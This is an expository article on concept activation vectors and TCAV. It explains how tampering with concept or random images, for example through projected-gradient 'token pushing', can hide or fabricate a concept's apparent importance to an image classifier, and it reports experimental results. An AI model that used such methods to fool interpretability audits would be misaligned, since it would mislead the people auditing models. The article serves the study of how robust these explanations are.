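# Whether concept-based explanations can be made to give false positive and false negative interpretations of a classifier

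## What a concept-based explanation says and when it is false

A concept-based explanation describes how a human-understandable concept, such as "striped", relates to the output of a machine-learning model, such as an image classifier's decision that a photograph shows a zebra. Researchers developed these explanations as an alternative to heatmaps, which score every pixel for its importance. A heatmap can show that a decision depended on the animal's flank, but not whether the stripes, the colour or the outline mattered. A radiologist checking a diagnosis thinks about bone spurs and joint spaces, and an explanation in those terms is easier to compare with medical knowledge. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), a review of the field, lists uses in tumour detection, heart imaging and the classification of tropical cyclones.

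Concept-based explanations can be wrong, and researchers have also made them wrong on purpose. They have made a concept that a classifier relies on appear irrelevant (a false negative) and a concept it ignores appear important (a false positive).

### The classifier and its activations

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and computes a score for each class on a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest score. Most classifiers are neural networks, which compute the scores in a series of layers, each turning the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The layers between the pixels and the final scores are hidden layers, and the numbers a hidden layer computes for an image are that image's activations. If the layer computes *m* numbers, every image corresponds to a point in a space of *m* dimensions.

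The gradient of a class score is a list of *m* slopes, one for each activation. Each slope measures how fast the class score rises or falls when that activation increases slightly.

### TCAV step by step

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which is still one of the most widely used concept-based methods. It works on a trained network without retraining it. An analyst can use it to test, for example, whether stripes matter to the class "zebra".

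The analyst first collects a set of concept images, which show the concept (for example, photographs of striped objects), and a set of non-concept images, which are usually random photographs. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes. The sets can be small. To test whether arms matter to the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues gathered 30 pictures of each concept with a search engine.

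The analyst then runs both sets through the network up to a chosen hidden layer, records the activations, and trains a linear probe on them. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and sorts images by whether the sum exceeds a threshold. This creates a flat boundary in the space of activations, with the concept images on one side and the non-concept images on the other. The separation is rarely perfect, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical accuracy of 80 to 95 per cent. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the concept images.

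Only at this stage do the zebras come in. For each of a set of zebra photographs, the analyst computes the gradient of the zebra score at the chosen layer and takes its dot product with the CAV, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The outcome is the sensitivity of the zebra score to the concept:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here x is the image, f(x) its activations at the chosen layer, h the network's computation from that layer to the zebra score, and v the CAV. S is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move along the CAV. If S is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score.

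In a layer with only two activations, a gradient of (2, −1) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) give S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. With a CAV of (−0.6, 0.8), the same network and the same zebra photograph give S = −1.2 − 0.8 = −2.0. The gradient comes from the network and the photograph, while the CAV comes from the images that the analyst collected, so changing those images can reverse the sign of S without changing the network.

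### The sign score and the magnitude score

One sensitivity concerns one photograph. To describe the whole class, the analyst has to summarise many of them, and the literature uses two summaries. The sign score, which Kim and colleagues proposed, is the share of class images with positive sensitivity:

sign score = (number of zebra images with S > 0) / (number of zebra images)

The sign score lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that the concept mostly pushes the class score up, and a value near 0 usually means that it mostly pushes the class score down. A neutral concept scores about 0.5, so a sign score of 0.1 for "striped" would indicate that the concept counts against "zebra", not that it has no influence.

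The magnitude score is the average of the sensitivities themselves. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) uses this version in most of its attacks and averages over the images that the network assigns to the class.

The two summaries can disagree. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs have a sensitivity of 0.1 and the other 10 have a sensitivity of −2, the sign score is 0.9, which suggests a strongly favourable concept. The magnitude score is (9 − 20) / 100 = −0.11, which suggests a slightly unfavourable one.

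*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) attributes a further weakness of the sign score to its jump at zero. When a concept has little influence, the sensitivities are close to zero, and chance differences in the choice of images flip the signs of many of them. Using more images makes the CAV more stable but does not necessarily stabilise the score. The paper replaces each yes-or-no vote with a smooth one, so that a sensitivity close to zero counts as about one half. The magnitude score has no such jump, but it also has no fixed scale. Gradients differ in size between networks and between layers, so a magnitude score of 0.3 means little without a baseline for comparison.

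### The test against random concepts

Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even two sets of random photographs, so a high score might be due to chance. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, name two sources of chance: the random images the analyst draws and the randomness in training the probe.

To guard against such accidents, Kim and colleagues train the probe many times, typically 500, each time with a fresh batch of random images. They then apply a two-sided t-test to the resulting scores and accept the concept as related to the class if the scores differ reliably from 0.5. In their experiments on GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, some CAVs for "dotted" produced high scores for "zebra" at one layer, and the test removed them.

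Later users compare the concept directly with random ones. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs with the same concept images and different random sets, and a second group of CAVs with pairs of random sets. They then compare the two groups' average scores using a Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to differ in spread, and a concept passes if p is below 0.01. The baseline is the average score of the random CAVs, which is often very close to 0.5. Brown and Kvinge apply a similar comparison to magnitude scores. If a concept passes, the random choice of images does not easily explain its score, but the test has limits that matter a lot when someone has tampered with the images.

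### Concept bottleneck models

TCAV explains a network that has already been trained for another purpose, while the other main family of methods builds the concepts into the classifier. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a classifier that first predicts a list of named concepts from the image and then computes the class from that list alone. One of their models predicts ten clinical features of a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and grades the severity of arthritis from them. Another predicts 112 attributes of a bird and then picks one of 200 species. Training requires images with both concept and class labels, and the two stages can be trained independently, in sequence, or jointly. The predicted concepts serve as the explanation, and users can correct them. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur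 is a flaw in the image can change that entry and see how the grade changes. Although the class depends on the image only through the list, the predicted values can carry additional information about the image, a problem known as concept leakage. The second stage may then rely on that information instead of the concept, which, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes, undermines both the interpretation of the concepts and the effect of corrections. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, also describe attacks that add or delete concepts in the list without changing the predicted class.

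### Two kinds of false explanation

A concept-based explanation gives a false positive interpretation when it presents a concept as important although the classifier does not use it. It gives a false negative interpretation when it presents a concept as unimportant although the classifier relies on it. The examples below assume a classifier that recognises zebras partly by their stripes and does not use the concept of corgis to recognise honeycombs.

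| | The concept appears important | The concept appears unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| **The classifier uses the concept** | Correct: "striped" matters to "zebra" | False negative interpretation: "striped" does not matter to "zebra" |
| **The classifier does not use the concept** | False positive interpretation: "corgi" matters to "honeycomb" | Correct: "corgi" does not matter to "honeycomb" |

The table labels a concept as either important or unimportant, while TCAV gives it a numerical score. The analyst chooses the threshold, and will usually call a concept important if its score is clearly higher than the scores of random concepts. An attack can therefore distort an explanation without making it false as the table defines it. If the magnitude score for "striped" drops by half but remains well above the random baseline, an analyst would still conclude that stripes matter. The explanation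 gives a false negative interpretation only when the score is no longer distinguishable from the baseline, or when the analyst ranks several concepts and "striped" falls below concepts that matter less.

### Present, encoded and used

Whether an explanation is false depends on whether the classifier uses the concept. Two weaker claims are easy to mistake for this one.

A concept is present in an image if the image shows it, which people can check by looking. A concept is encoded in a layer if the layer's activations contain information about it. The usual evidence is a linear probe that separates concept images from non-concept images with high accuracy. A classifier uses a concept if changing the encoded information would change the class score.

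TCAV's sensitivity is a slope, and it can be computed for every photograph of a zebra, including one in which fog hides the stripes. TCAV therefore does not test whether the concept is present. Likewise, a high score for "bone spur" in a network that grades arthritis does not mean that a particular patient has a bone spur.

The distinction between encoding a concept and using it is harder to handle. Schnoor, Said and colleagues use the probe's accuracy to show whether the network encodes the concept, and the sensitivities are meant to show whether the network uses it. An accurate probe alone is not evidence that the network uses the concept. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that neuroscientists have met the same problem. Researchers can read the category of a seen object from activity in many parts of the human visual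 system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrated the gap between what can be decoded from an image classifier's activations and what the classifier uses. They trained a vision transformer to count squares and rectangles until it made no errors. This type of network divides an image into patches and computes a separate list of activations for each patch. They used linear probes to measure how well a single patch's activations revealed the total count. To test which activations the network used, they applied activation patching, which meant copying activations from one image's run into another's and checking whether the answer changed.

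In the final layers, probes could read the count with more than 90 per cent accuracy from patches containing an object, but replacing those patches' activations no longer changed the answer, so the network made no further use of the information. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly on the same patches, yet replacing the activations could flip the answer from one to two or back. The experiment shows that a probe can mislead in both directions, but it covers only one small network and artificial images, so it does not show how common the mismatch is. The middle-layer result also fits a general caution in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form the probe cannot recover.

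### Why "false" needs independent evidence

TCAV goes further than the probe because it uses the gradient of the network's class score. A high TCAV score still doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, because the CAV is estimated from example images and may point towards something that merely occurs alongside the concept.

Yeh and colleagues give a simple case. A model's output depends only on whether an animal is black or white. In the available images, 90 per cent of the cats are white and 90 per cent of the dogs are black. The CAV for "cat" will then lie close to the CAV for "white", and TCAV can give "cat" a high score although the model makes no use of the species. To expose the error, someone has to change the species and leave the colour alone. The causal concept effect formalises this comparison:

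causal concept effect = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

The first term is the model's average output when the experimenter puts the concept into the images, and the second is the average when the experimenter takes it out. The difference is zero for "cat" in this example. This measure is harder to obtain than a TCAV score because it requires images in which only the concept changes. Researchers either construct such images or approximate them with a generative model.

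Evidence that a network uses a concept can also come from its activations or its training. Experimenters can remove the information about a concept from the activations and see whether performance suffers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites an early study of this kind, from 2021, which found that a probe's accuracy need not match the importance of the information to the task. Kim and colleagues instead wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, trained networks on captions of varying reliability, and tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network whose accuracy held up must have been using the picture. They called the result an approximate ground truth, which is fair because a network can use both the picture and the caption to different degrees.

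Most attacks on concept-based explanations do not include such a check. Brown and Kvinge chose pairs like "striped" and "zebra" because the association is obvious, and relied on that association and the pre-attack TCAV score instead. Their experiments still support a weaker conclusion that needs no ground truth. The attack does not change the network, so if "striped" appears important before the attack and unimportant after it, at least one of the two results must be wrong. Independent evidence is needed to determine which.

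The second answer misleads the analyst, who does not know about the attack and so takes a result labelled "striped" to be about stripes. A defender of TCAV might object that the answer is correct, since it accurately describes a CAV that no longer points towards stripes, but that only makes the arithmetic correct.

### Four inputs that an attacker could alter

Brown and Kvinge describe a concept-based explanation as a function of four inputs:

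explanation = T(model, concept images, non-concept images, thing explained)

TCAV explains a set of images from one class, such as zebras, while other methods may explain a single neuron. The explanation depends on much besides the classifier, and someone could interfere with any of its inputs.

An attacker who controls the model could alter the network itself, as earlier researchers did to manipulate heatmaps. An attacker could also alter the images being explained, but altering one zebra photograph changes only the explanation of that photograph and barely affects a score computed over hundreds. Brown and Kvinge focus on the concept images because a laboratory may collect a few dozen of them once and reuse them for years, so tampering with them once would distort every later explanation that involves the concept. The non-concept images received less attention until Schnoor, Tiomoko and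 colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Concept activation vectors* that the CAV can depend strongly on them and that their choice is rather arbitrary. An analyst may swap one set of random photographs for another without recording the change.

These attacks borrow their technique from the older adversarial example, an image altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier predicts the wrong class. Anyone who knows the right class can see that mistake. An attack on an explanation instead targets the account of how the classifier works. When the attacker alters only the concept images, the classifier's predictions stay the same, so no test of its accuracy will reveal the attack.

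The motives for manipulating an explanation also differ. Brown and Kvinge imagine an attacker who wants to discredit a sound classifier of stop signs, either by making "red" appear unimportant or by making "blue sky" appear important. It is at least as easy to imagine someone who wants to make a flawed classifier look sound. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used network, and a company that found something similar in its own product would have a reason to hide it.

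## Theory: why the importance score can be pushed up or down

An attacker who does not change the classifier or the photographs under study cannot change the gradient, so they have to change the CAV. The simplest way of computing a CAV is enough to show how this produces both false positives and false negatives.

### The mean-difference CAV

A mean-difference CAV is the average activation of the concept images minus that of the non-concept images, so it needs no trained probe. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call this vector PatternCAV and recommend it as a more precise estimate of a concept's direction than a probe gives.

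In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues derive its expected value and its spread. Let the activations of the concept images have mean μc and covariance Σc, and those of the non-concept images mean μn and covariance Σn. (A covariance matrix records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together.) With nc concept images and nn non-concept images,

expected CAV = μc − μn

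covariance of the CAV = Σc / nc + Σn / nn

The first line holds because the expected value of a sample average equals the mean of the distribution the samples are drawn from. The second holds because averaging n independent images divides the variance by n, and the variance of the difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances.

The expected sensitivity follows in one more step. For a given photograph the gradient g is a fixed list of numbers, so

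expected S = g · μc − g · μn

The two means depend on images that the analyst chose. Shifting the concept mean by δ changes the score by g · δ, and shifting the non-concept mean by δ changes it by −g · δ. Moving the concept images' activations along the gradient therefore raises the score, and moving them against it lowers the score, whether or not the classifier uses the concept. A shift at right angles to the gradient does not change this raw score.

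The magnitude score averages S over the class images, which equals the dot product of the CAV and the average gradient. An attacker therefore needs only the direction of that average gradient to change the score for a whole class. Because only averages affect the score, moving all thirty images in a concept set slightly has the same effect as moving three of them ten times as far.

### A worked example in two dimensions

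Suppose a layer has two activations, and the class score rises with the first but does not depend on the second, so the gradient is (1, 0) for every image. The mean activations are (1, 1) for the non-concept images, (3, 1) for the striped images and (1, 3) for the dotted images. The classifier therefore uses the activation that distinguishes striped images from non-concept images on average, but not the one that distinguishes dotted images.

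| Situation | CAV | Sensitivity | Sensitivity with a unit-length CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, untouched | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Dotted, untouched | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Dotted, after its mean moves to (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Striped, after its mean moves to (1.2, 1) | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Striped, after the non-concept mean moves to (5, 1) | (−2, 0) | −2 | −1 |

In the third row, the dotted images produce the activations of striped ones. The analyst believes that the score of 2 is about dots, which is a false positive interpretation. In the fourth row, the striped images have lost most of what set them apart from random images, and the score drops by 90 per cent.

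In the last row, only the non-concept images change. They now lie further along the gradient than the striped images, so stripes seem to count against the class. With the same non-concept images, the dotted CAV becomes (−4, 2) and its score becomes −4, although the classifier still ignores dots. Analysts commonly reuse one pool of random photographs for every concept they test, so a single change to the pool would affect all of them.

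The gradient here is the same for every image, so one CAV gives every image the same sensitivity, and the sign score is either 0 or 1. A real classifier also has a constant gradient when only averaging and a linear step lie between the chosen layer and the class score. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran TCAV with the default settings of the software library Captum, and 95.8 per cent of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. In such a setting, a small turn of the CAV can switch a concept's score between 0 and 1.

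### Shortening the CAV and turning it

In the fourth row, the magnitude TCAV score falls from 2 to 0.2 if the analyst uses the CAV without scaling it, while the sign score stays at 1 because 0.2 is still positive. Scaling the CAV to length 1, as Kim and colleagues do in their definition of sensitivity, returns the magnitude score to its original value. An attack that only shortens the CAV would therefore change neither score for an analyst who scales it, provided the two means were known exactly.

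In practice the analyst estimates them from samples, and a short CAV is easily lost in sampling noise. In their later paper on α-TCAV, Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of one photograph as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N is the number of sampled images. The chance that it comes out positive is

P(S > 0) = Φ(√N · μ / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose σ is 4 and N is 25. The honest striped score, with μ = 2, is then positive in 99 per cent of runs. With μ = 0.2 the figure is 60 per cent, and an average over many runs would put the sign score not far above the neutral 0.5. Since the score is ten times smaller, the analyst needs a hundred times as many images to make the sign as reliable as before.

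Noise also prevents scaling the CAV to unit length from fixing the problem. A real layer has thousands of activations, and chance differences between samples add length to the CAV in directions unrelated to the class score. If they add a component of length 1 at right angles to the gradient, the sensitivity after scaling is 2/√5, or about 0.89, for the untampered striped images and 0.2/√1.04, or about 0.20, for the tampered ones.

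Turning the CAV works even without noise. If the striped mean moves to (1.2, 3), the CAV is (0.2, 2) and its unit-length sensitivity is 0.1. The sensitivity is still positive, but a slightly larger turn would make it negative. An attacker who doesn't know which of the two scores the analyst will use should therefore change the CAV's direction rather than its length.

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, observed both effects in real activations, though in language models. To steer a language model, engineers compute the same difference of means from examples with and without some behaviour, such as seeking power, and add it to the activations. When the researchers replaced some of the examples with random strings of characters, the vector became shorter but hardly changed direction. Replacing them with examples of a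 different behaviour turned the vector towards that behaviour. The researchers also swapped the labels of some pairs. Swapping a share p of the pairs multiplies the expected vector by 1 − 2p, so at 30 per cent it keeps its direction but loses 60 per cent of its length.

Steering mostly withstood corruption of 10 to 20 per cent of the data, and a robust estimate of the mean, which gives less weight to examples far from the centre, often repaired the damage from heavier corruption. These results probably do not extend to TCAV, because the robust estimate needs a majority of uncorrupted examples, and a person with access to a folder of thirty concept images can alter all of them.

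### The choice of non-concept images

The non-concept mean carries the same weight as the concept mean in the formula for the expected score, but users of TCAV take much more care over the concept images. In one experiment, Schnoor and colleagues contrasted the concept "blue" with pure noise instead of photographs.

Kim and colleagues also propose relative CAVs, for which the analyst deliberately contrasts one concept with another, such as brown hair with black hair, instead of with random images. In the two-dimensional example, contrasting the dotted images with the striped ones gives the CAV (−2, 2) and a score of −2, whereas contrasting them with random images gave a score of 0. Both scores are correct. The score of 0 measures the effect of making an image more dotted, and the score of −2 measures the effect of making it more dotted and less striped at the same time. A reader who sees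 only "dotted: −2" will probably conclude that the classifier treats dots as evidence against the class.

The same thing can happen by accident. If the pool of random photographs contains so many fences, barcodes and striped shirts that its mean moves from (1, 1) to (2, 1), the score for "striped" drops from 2 to 1. No mean is neutral for every concept, so it is hard to say what the right pool would have been. This makes tampering with non-concept images harder to prove than tampering with concept images, since almost any picture can pass as random, while a picture in the "striped" folder should show stripes.

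### Other ways of computing a CAV

Most users of TCAV train a linear probe instead of subtracting means, so it matters how far the argument applies to other methods. It applies fully to FastCAV, a faster method introduced in *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025). The FastCAV vector runs from the mean of all images, concept and non-concept together, to the mean of the concept images. The overall mean lies on the straight line between the two separate means, so the vector has the same direction as the mean-difference CAV. Schnoor and colleagues show that the FastCAV, before scaling, is nn/(nc + nn) times the mean-difference CAV. It is half as long when the sets are of equal size, and three quarters as long with 50 concept images and 150 non-concept images. Once both vectors are scaled to length 1 they are identical, so an attack on one also works on the other.

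The result for ridge regression is approximate. Ridge regression finds weights that predict each image's label (+1 for concept, −1 for non-concept) from its activations, with a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weight vector. When λ is large and the two sets are of equal size, the penalty outweighs the information about how activations vary together, so the weight vector is roughly proportional to the difference between the two sets' mean activations. With a small λ, that information affects the weights, and their direction can differ from that of the mean difference.

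A common choice of probe is the support vector machine, which places the boundary so as to leave a wide margin between the two sets. According to Schmalwasser and colleagues, it finds the FastCAV direction if the activations follow normal distributions with equal spread in all directions and the layer has many more activations than there are images. They admit that these assumptions are strong. If the spread differs between directions, Fisher's discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups, gives a more general formula:

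CAV ∝ Σ⁻¹ (μc − μn)

Here Σ is the covariance within the two groups. Shifting the concept mean by δ now changes the score by an amount proportional to g · Σ⁻¹δ. If an attacker moves the activations of every concept image by the same step along the gradient, Σ doesn't change, and the score rises because g · Σ⁻¹g is always positive for a covariance matrix Σ. A step in the opposite direction lowers the score. The effect has the same sign as in the mean-difference case but a different size. This gives a theoretical reason to expect that attacks on the linear probe will work for several explanation methods without modification, as Brown and Kvinge report from their experiments with altered images.

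The methods can still give different results on unaltered images. Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional case in which the concept direction is at right angles to the gradient, so the correct sensitivity is zero. They added noise unrelated to the concept and rotated the noise through different angles. The mean-difference CAV gave a sensitivity of zero throughout, while the sensitivity from a trained probe changed with the angle.

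The same thing happens in the striped and dotted example if both activations have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Fisher's formula changes the dotted CAV from (0, 2) to (−1.33, 2.67), so the dotted concept gets a score of −1.33 even though the classifier ignores it. The probe gives the first activation a negative weight because subtracting part of it cancels noise that the two activations share. This helps to separate the images, which is the probe's purpose, but it makes the vector a worse description of the concept. False scores can therefore occur without an attacker, so a score that looks wrong is not by itself evidence of tampering.

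### A worst-case attack in activation space

Schnoor and colleagues also ask how far an attacker could go with full control over the CAV. They leave the images out of it and optimise the vector w directly. For each class k the attacker names a sign to avoid, sk, which is +1 to push the sensitivities below zero and −1 to push them above. The objective is to make the number of sensitivities with the unwanted sign as small as possible:

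minimise over w: Σk (number of entries of sk · X(k)w that are greater than 0)

A count changes in jumps and gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so the paper replaces it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The paper defines X(k) as the matrix of class k's activations. However, a sensitivity multiplies the CAV by gradients, so an attack on the TCAV score itself would need X(k) to contain gradients instead.

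The paper tests the attack on one layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A pair of histograms shows how the sensitivities of three classes are distributed under two choices of signs. The paper does not report a success rate, compare the results numerically with an unattacked CAV, or test other layers or networks. It presents the experiment as an illustration and leaves a general study of robustness to later work.

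The attack's success is unsurprising. Setting the sensitivities of 300 photographs to chosen values means solving 300 linear equations in as many unknowns as the layer has activations, which Schmalwasser and colleagues give as 100,352 for the last convolutional layer of the larger ResNet-50. As long as no photograph's gradient is a linear combination of the others, an exact solution exists for any pattern of signs. The experiment therefore confirms that the TCAV score has no built-in protection against a maliciously chosen CAV, but it is weak evidence about attacks that are feasible in practice.

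A real attacker has to get the vector from images, which for a mean-difference CAV means finding concept images whose average activation is μn + w. There may be no such images. Many layers, for instance, replace negative numbers with zero, so the average activation there can't be negative. The attacker could aim for a shorter vector in the same direction, which is easier to reach but more affected by sampling noise. Even if suitable images exist, they may no longer look like the concept to a person.

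The objective also contains no term that keeps w useful as a probe. A vector chosen only for its signs may fail to separate the concept images from the non-concept images, and an analyst who checks the probe's accuracy would notice. Experiments are needed to determine whether small changes to real images can overcome these obstacles.

### Chance error and deliberate bias

Collecting more random images is an obvious response to an unstable score, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* shows how much this reduces the variance of the concept activation vector (CAV). Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept images fixed, as an analyst with a few dozen labelled pictures would, and increase the number N of random images. For the mean-difference CAV, the total variance is exactly the sum of the variances of the single activations divided by N, so doubling N halves it. For a probe trained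 by logistic regression, they prove that the variance falls at the same rate when N is large.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on images, tables, text and models that combine pictures with text. They used between 10 and 300 random examples and computed 50 CAVs at each size. The variance fell roughly as 1/N, though some methods fit this pattern better than others. In ResNet-50, the fitted curve for the mean difference falls almost to zero. For a probe trained with hinge loss, the default in common TCAV software, the fitted curve drops only from about 0.8 at ten random images to about 0.5. Sign scores behaved even worse because they jump at zero. To stabilize sign scores, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging over many runs of modest size, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs.

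All of this concerns the scatter of the CAV around its own limit. The limit depends on the concept images and on the distribution that supplies the random ones, and more samples bring the CAV closer to it whether or not someone has tampered with either. If an attacker has shifted the concept mean by b, the error of a mean-difference CAV has two parts (leaving aside the honest sampling error in the concept images):

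expected squared error = |b|² + (sum of the variances of the activations) / N

Using more random images shrinks only the second part. If the mean of the dotted images has moved to (3, 1) and the first activation has a standard deviation of 4 among random images, the analyst finds a score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1 when using 16 random images. With 1,600 random images, the standard deviation falls to 0.1, so the score of 2 looks more reliable even though the correct score is still 0.

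The usual significance test has the same weakness. Only the random images change from run to run, so a shift in the concept images affects every run and makes the results agree. A tampered "dotted" concept will pass the test because its score is consistently high. If the attacker has altered the pool of random photographs instead, every run draws from the altered pool, so that shift persists too.

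Adding images reduces the effect of tampering only if they come from a source the attacker didn't reach. If an analyst adds 270 untampered dotted images to 30 tampered ones, the mean moves back to (1.2, 2.8) and the false score falls from 2 to 0.2. Replacing the random photographs with new ones from an independent collection would entirely remove a shift in the non-concept mean.

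## Experiments that hide a concept the classifier relies on

The formula for the score implies that an attacker can hide a concept by moving the average activation of its images. Brown and Kvinge tested whether small changes to real photographs can move that average far enough. They posted a first version of their paper in 2021 and published the final one at a computer-vision workshop in 2023. Their token pushing (TP) attack alters the concept images slightly so that their activations move to a place the attacker chooses. To hide a concept, they used the untargeted version, which stops the network from representing the images as examples of that concept. A targeted version makes the network represent them like images of a different concept. He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) reused the targeted version in *GCAV* to test a method that merges CAVs from several layers.

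### How the attack changes the images

The attacker collects images that have nothing to do with the concept, runs them through a copy of the classifier up to a chosen layer, and averages their activations. This average, μU, is the target. For each concept image x, the attacker then looks for a change δ to the pixels that brings the image's activations f(x + δ) as close to the target as possible:

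minimise over δ: ‖f(x + δ) − μU‖, where no pixel value changes by more than ε

Brown and Kvinge set the limit ε to 8/255, so a pixel's red, green and blue values, which range from 0 to 255, can each change by up to 8 in either direction. They describe such changes as subtle but do not report showing the altered images to anyone.

Brown and Kvinge found δ with projected gradient descent, a standard method for making adversarial examples. At each step, the method calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would bring the activations closer to the target, and changes each value slightly in that direction. It then brings any value that has passed the limit back within it. They ran 20 steps per image.

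Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. InceptionV1, the network in the main experiments, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 150,528 values in total. Suppose that changing any one value by the full 8 levels moves some activation by 0.001. If the attacker chooses every change to move the activation in the same direction, it moves by about 150. If each value goes up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the activation typically moves by only about 0.4. The difference will be smaller in a real network, which is not linear, but it is why an experiment on such an attack needs a comparison with random noise.

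### Why the probe loses the concept

The attacker uses the classifier only to compute activations and gradients, so the attack changes nothing in TCAV's calculation except the CAV.

For a mean-difference CAV, the effect follows from the formula of Schnoor and colleagues. Brown and Kvinge drew both the unrelated images and the non-concept images at random from the same large collection, so their averages should be nearly equal. An attacker who moves the concept images 90 per cent of the way to the target therefore removes about 90 per cent of the CAV's length. In the two-dimensional example, this reduces the unscaled score for "striped" from 2 to 0.2. The attacker does not need to know which random photographs the analyst will use, as long as they come from a similar source.

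Brown and Kvinge trained a linear probe instead of subtracting means, and a trained probe can react differently. The simplest case is a support vector machine with one striped image and one non-concept image. It looks for the smallest weights that put the two images 2 units apart on its scale, from −1 to +1. If d is the difference between their activations, the solution is

CAV = 2d / |d|²

A smaller difference thus leads to larger weights. If the two images differed only in stripes, moving them closer together would raise the sensitivity instead of lowering it. But real images always differ in other ways. Suppose these two also differ by 1 on the second activation, which has no influence on the zebra score. Before the attack, d is (2, 1) and the sensitivity is 0.8. Afterward, d is (0.2, 1) and the sensitivity is about 0.38, because the probe now separates the images mainly by the second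 activation and its CAV points less in the direction of stripes.

With 40 concept images, 50 random ones and many thousands of activations, a linear probe can nearly always separate the training images perfectly, even if the separation has nothing to do with the concept. The probe may be using chance differences, traces of the attack, or both, since every concept image now carries a pattern produced by the same procedure and the random images do not. Brown and Kvinge do not report how far the activations moved or how much the CAV's direction changed, so we don't know how much each effect contributes.

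### The design of the experiments

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of the concept images came from the Describable Textures Dataset, which sorts photographs by texture. For the untargeted attack, Brown and Kvinge picked six pairs of concept and class with what they call "straightforward associations": striped with zebra, honeycombed with honeycomb, and scaly with each of four snakes (green, hognose, water and king).

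For stripes, the concept images were 40 images of the texture, and the unrelated images were 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. The non-concept images were 70 separate sets of 50 random ImageNet photographs, and the same 70 sets were reused for every pair.

They ran the attack once for each layer, using a target computed at that layer. They then ran TCAV 70 times on every layer, once per random set, with both the original and the altered concept images. This also tests the case where the attacker guesses wrong about which layer the analyst will examine.

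A second set of experiments used a ResNet-18 trained to recognise birds from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection. The concepts were attributes from the collection's image labels, such as a red main colour or a needle-shaped bill.

### Stripes and zebras

Brown and Kvinge published numerical results for the zebra experiment at four layers of InceptionV1, from mixed3a, the nearest to the pixels, to mixed4b. Each entry is the magnitude score for "striped", averaged over the random sets. The last column gives the range of the margins of error across the four layers. These margins probably mark 95 per cent confidence intervals, as in the paper's plots.

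| Concept images | mixed3a | mixed3b | mixed4a | mixed4b | Margin of error (±) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.01–0.04 |
| With Gaussian noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Attack on the class scores | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Attack on mixed3a | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Attack on mixed3b | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.03–0.10 |
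| Attack on mixed4a | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.05–0.11 |
| Attack on mixed4b | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.06–0.10 |
| Attack on mixed4c | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.05–0.09 |
| Attack on mixed4d | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.06–0.10 |

The attack lowered the score in all 28 combinations. The average score across the four layers fell from 0.73 for unaltered images to 0.31 for attacked images. Most attacked scores lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and the highest is 0.44.

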